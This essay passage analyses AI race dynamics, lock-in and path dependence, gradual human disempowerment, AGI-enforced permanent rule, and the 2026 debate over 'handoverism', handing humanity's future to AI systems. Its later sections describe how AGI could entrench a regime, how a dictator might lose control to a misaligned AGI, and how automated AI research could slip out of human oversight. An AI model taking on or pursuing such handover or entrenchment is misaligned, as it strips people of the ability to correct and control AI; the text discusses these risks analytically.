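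A company's restraint can also influence its rivals. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice afterwards. In the two-developer game, this works like a bonus for going slowly, and even a small bonus can change a developer's choice when the payoffs are as close as 0.475 and 0.45. Mowshowitz likes the idea but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for it to work well, which encourages the others to speed up. The method probably spreads safety measures that are easy to adopt better than those that put a company at a disadvantage. A rival can copy an evaluation to attract staff, but it could lose customers if it went six weeks without a new model.

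### Who gains from a slowdown

Others share Karpf's suspicion that Anthropic would benefit from its own proposals. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's earlier call for a pause as part of a long effort to strengthen its market position.

The two-developer game shows why this matters even if Anthropic is sincere. Suppose an agreement freezes the developers' positions, so that the leader expects 70 percent of the prize and the follower 30 percent, but either could expect 90 percent by breaking the agreement alone. The leader does better to keep the agreement once the chance that racing ends in disaster exceeds about 26 percent, while the follower does better to break it unless that chance exceeds 68 percent. Even if the follower could expect only 60 percent from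 racing, it would accept a risk of just over half. An agreement that the leader finds generous may therefore fail because the follower has too little to lose.

Legislators could answer Sacks's objection by exempting small developers and applying the strictest limits to whichever lab has the most capable models. Such limits would burden Anthropic more than its competitors, and its response would be a fair test of how much its support for regulation depends on being ahead.

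The other main objection is that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. According to Axios, American labs and officials fear this because Chinese open-weight models are already closing the gap. In Mowshowitz's summary of his essay, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The two positions are compatible if "reasonable precautions" take months. The United States can use its lead to work on safety without falling behind, but a slowdown that outlasts the lead needs China's participation.

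Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is a sensible way to play a stag hunt, but the United States would give up part of its lead before knowing whether China will agree. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips. The controls make cheating less attractive by reducing what China could win by racing. But they also reduce the share China could expect under an agreement, and the history of textile machinery suggests that they will become less effective over time.

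Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules within countries than between them, since national governments already exist to make competing companies obey the same law. An international body could inspect data centers as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. Countries that agreed to limits could also build their data centers where the other side could easily destroy them if the agreement broke down, so that each would gain less by cheating. Some researchers expect the threat of sabotage to restrain rival countries even without an agreement. Carlsmith thinks relying on that threat would be dangerously unstable, because a country that learned to protect its data centers would no longer have a reason to hold back. Carlsmith also warns that a body strong enough to enforce limits everywhere could itself concentrate too much power.

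## When choices about AI become hard to reverse

A slowdown is useful only if people can still change course when it ends. How easily they can do so depends partly on path dependence, which means that early choices or accidents affect later outcomes. A precise model of this is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

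### Early draws and late ones

At the start, the expected final share of red is 1/2. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the expected final share rises to 2/3. If the urn starts with fifty balls of each colour, a red first draw raises the expected share only to 51/101, or about 0.505. Raising it to 2/3 would take fifty extra red balls.

The smaller urn is also much less predictable. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share of red between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it starts with fifty of each, the final share falls between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95 percent of the time. So anyone who wants to change the mix has the most influence at the first draw. In real life, as Collingridge pointed out, that is usually when they know least about which option is better.

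In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur described markets in which one technology takes over completely. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A by ten points and half prefer B by ten points. Each purchase makes a technology one point better for later buyers, because more people can repair it and make accessories for it. Once A is eleven buyers ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer B choose A, and nobody buys B again. If buyers arrive in random order, one technology gets that far ahead after 121 purchases on average. The winner may be the worse technology, since the other might have improved faster with as many users.

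Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, replied that lasting lock-in to a clearly inferior technology is rare. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they examined the QWERTY keyboard, the most famous supposed case. The main evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was a badly designed wartime Navy study in which the layout's inventor, August Dvorak, may have been involved. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that such cases should be rare in general, because the owner of a much better technology can make money by helping people switch, for example with a discount or an adapter.

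This is a good reason to be sceptical when someone says that a product has trapped its users, but it is less reassuring about political power. Nobody can profit from restoring citizens' influence over a government that no longer needs them, the way a company can profit from selling people a better keyboard.

### Contracts, data centres and dependence

Money already committed to AI makes it costly to slow down. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, as it just had, the company would take in that much in less than two years. Anthropic could still sell its existing models during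 a slowdown, but a company with such commitments has a strong reason to resist anything that would hold back its growth for long.

The wider economy may be less dependent on AI than people fear. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, wrote that trillions of dollars were at stake in AI, that the money was circulating among a few companies, and that the economy depended on the technology's success. But the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centers had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom.

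Those figures probably understate the financial risk. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank of England warned that stress in one part of the system could spread. A government that feared a crash might hesitate to restrain AI even if the industry's direct share of GDP was small.

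Firms can also lose the ability to work without AI. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the new code in Anthropic's own software, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026). Its engineers could presumably still write code, but a company that has dismissed its engineers or never trained new ones would need years to rebuild that ability.

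Voters have shown that they can oppose the AI industry's physical infrastructure. On 3 November 2026, they sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a national poll from earlier that year in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their community and 77 percent worried that data centers would raise electricity costs.

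People do act collectively through these votes, but they are deciding where companies build rather than what AI becomes. A developer that loses in one town can try another. It could also win over many of these voters by paying for its own power and water, without changing its models. The votes would slow AI development only if so many places refused new construction that computing became scarce, and even then some construction would move abroad.

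A government guarantee of AI companies' debts would be a clear warning sign, because taxpayers would then lose money whenever the government slowed the industry down. Lenders and suppliers can keep more options open by writing contracts that allow a delay if a regulator orders one. Hospitals, banks and public agencies can hold drills in which they work without AI for a day. Chips go out of date within several years, so companies have to decide repeatedly whether to renew the largest part of their investment. Each renewal is a chance to change course, which dams and railways rarely offer.

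### When states and firms need people less

People could lose influence even if no one set out to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Citizens vote and choose what to buy, but they also do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army. Nobody has seen a modern society in which that dependence was absent, so it is easy to overlook how much it matters. The feedback runs roughly like this:

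1. Firms and public agencies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income, so people have less to spend and less power to bargain with.
3. The owners of AI systems earn more, and use some of the money to win rules that make further automation easier.
4. The government collects more of its revenue from AI and less from wages, and AI takes over the work of officials, police and soldiers, who could once refuse an order.
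5. The government has less reason to protect people's interests when it makes the next set of rules, and the cycle repeats.

Culture can reinforce this process. If people get most of their news, advice and company from AI systems, the ideas that spread will increasingly suit the systems and their owners, and people may find it harder to see what they are losing.

AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to fund schools. Suppose each dollar a government spends on schools raises pupils' lifetime wages by three dollars, which it taxes at 40 percent, so it gets back $1.20. If competition from AI cuts the wage gain to two dollars, the government gets back only 80 cents, and schools become a net cost to the treasury. Voters could still insist on good schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason of its own to provide them.

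Countries that live on oil revenue are the usual precedent. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and argues that governments must pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly comfortable but have little say in how their rulers govern. The paper wrongly claims that most of them live in abject poverty, but comfort without political power is a better analogy for the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Norway also found oil but stayed democratic. It already had strong institutions when the money arrived, which suggests that the order of events matters and supports the case for acting early.

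Critics doubt that people would let the process run. Jedlička complains that nobody resists in such scenarios, and that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. The data center votes support his view, since people organised against a technology while most of them still had jobs. But some forms of resistance would stop working sooner than others. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a protest is more likely to succeed if soldiers might refuse to break it up. Opposition is therefore a good check on the process early on, but a much weaker one later.

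Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, raised a different doubt in a lecture at Harvard in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who expect AI to displace humanity, if told about today's models five or ten years ago, would have predicted far more joblessness by now. This is fair evidence that capable AI displaces people more slowly than they assumed. It can't show that displacement will never happen, and Ball accepted that much of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones.

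The change may also include a stage in which people still matter a great deal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. It also distinguishes disempowerment from deference. A person loses a good deal when an AI system distorts their picture of reality, but nothing important when they follow its advice on a tax form.

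Evidence that people have delegated decisions to AI does not by itself show that they have permanently lost influence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation leads to permanent disempowerment only if people lose every realistic way of restoring their influence. They may still be able to overrule the system, replace it, or change the institution that uses it.

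Tax statistics could give early warning that a government is coming to depend less on people's work. Individual income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages, supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in 2024. A steady fall in that share while total revenue rose would be a warning sign, and a worse one if spending on schools and health fell too. A tax on AI that gives every citizen a legal right to a share of the revenue could replace some of the bargaining power workers lose, provided legislators pass it while workers can still put pressure on them. Keeping people in the police and the army would mean they could still refuse an unlawful order.

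### Rulers who never have to leave

Someone who controls advanced AI could also close off choices on purpose. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the mental work that people can, could preserve a detailed set of values and run institutions that pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

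MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a dominant government might use AGI to make its constitution hard to reverse. The government would train an AGI to enforce the constitution and give it authority over the AI systems and robots that make up the army and police. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they had kept their goals.

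Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, the heirs wanted something else, the army switched sides or a foreign power intervened. MacAskill argues that advanced technology could remove each of these causes. Digital minds don't age, their designers set their goals, and machine soldiers need not defect. A single world power would have no foreign enemies. If there were several powers but defence were much easier than attack, each could hold its territory indefinitely.

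A ruler could start with temporary control and gradually make it permanent. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for the next 20, then for 40 more, and so on. A regime with a 10 percent chance of falling each decade has about a 35 percent chance of lasting a century. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per period but each period was twice as long as the last, starting with a decade, the regime would have the same chance of lasting more than 10,000 years. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

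In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that value lock-in would require one power to keep its values stable and then impose them everywhere. He thinks only a sudden runaway improvement in a single AI system could make this possible, and he doubts that will happen. The leading labs are now closely matched, which is evidence for his view. But a government needs a much smaller lead to entrench itself at home, because it has to overpower only its own citizens. Foreign competition might eventually bring it down, though Japan's rulers kept their political order for more than two centuries before Perry's ships arrived.

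MacAskill's argument also assumes that the ruler can make an AGI reliably loyal. Current alignment methods fall well short of that, so a would-be dictator could lose control to the AGI, which would also be bad for everyone else.

People with good intentions could also create the conditions for entrenchment. Scott Alexander wants to keep available a plan in which careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, then use their lead to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that this amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering plans of people who want their own side to win. His comparison seems too harsh about the motives but right about the position the plan creates, because a small group would hold a technology that nobody else could match, and everyone else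 would have to rely on its promise to share.

Entrenchment can be good. MacAskill notes that the American founders made some liberal values last for more than 250 years. But a permanent arrangement also makes its creators' mistakes permanent. Forethought's *Better Futures* proposes, among other things, making commitments explicitly temporary, so that a treaty or emergency law ends unless people renew it. An expiry date needs someone able to enforce it. English booksellers, for example, continued to treat copyright as permanent for decades after Parliament had limited it.

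One warning sign is a leader gaining sole authority to instruct the AI systems that the army and police use, particularly while extending emergency powers or postponing elections. Hitler's takeover of German radio was easy because an earlier government had centralised it. Legislators can make a similar takeover harder by requiring several independent officials to approve changes to military AI, and by letting outside inspectors check whether a model has secret instructions to obey one person.

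### The dispute over handover

In late 2026, people in the industry began to argue openly about "handoverism", the plan to let AI systems take charge of humanity's future. Alexander defended one version of it. In a passage Teslo quotes, he wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asked how anyone could be sure the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

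Many others expect a handover without wanting one. In *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture later published as an essay, Ball (2026) says the AI industry shares an intuition that handover is "inevitable", not a belief that it is good. Ball himself rejects that intuition.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that once the cars are clearly safer, it makes little sense for people to insist on driving. Mills also quoted Amodei as wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though Amodei had added that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

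Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he wrote that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security, and he distinguished an AI system that governs people from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of talking about human control while selling the same kind of automation. Williams (2026) replied on 5 December, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit. Williams also cited Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is one observer's impression and not a survey result.

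In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements, but complained that almost nobody who rejects handover has a workable alternative. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, for example, wants people to keep control by monitoring AI systems closely and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. But Barak's plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concluded that the only stable alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

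The comparison with self-driving cars supports delegating tasks to AI, but not handing over power permanently. When Cruise's cars proved unsafe, the company lost its licence and people went on driving, because they had only delegated a task and could take it back. Most of the benefits that supporters of handover describe, such as better medicine and safer transport, need only this kind of delegation. The mistake people would most need to correct is one about the AI's values, and a permanent transfer of power would prevent them from correcting it.

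Keeping delegation reversible gets harder as AI improves. People can take a task back from AI only if they can tell something has gone wrong and have another way to do the task. Competition also makes delegation harder to reverse. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz said that organisations have prospered in recent decades by giving more of themselves over to the machine world, whatever their original goals.

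AI research is the most important place to watch for a handover of control to AI, because it determines what the next systems will be like. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic said in November it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model on its own without substantial human oversight and understanding. If a leading lab abandoned that limit, or kept it in name only, with staff approving work they no longer understood, people would be losing control of AI's direction. Apollo Research, a safety lab, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated. A government could use these reports to see the change coming, but it would also need the power to stop a company from automating more.
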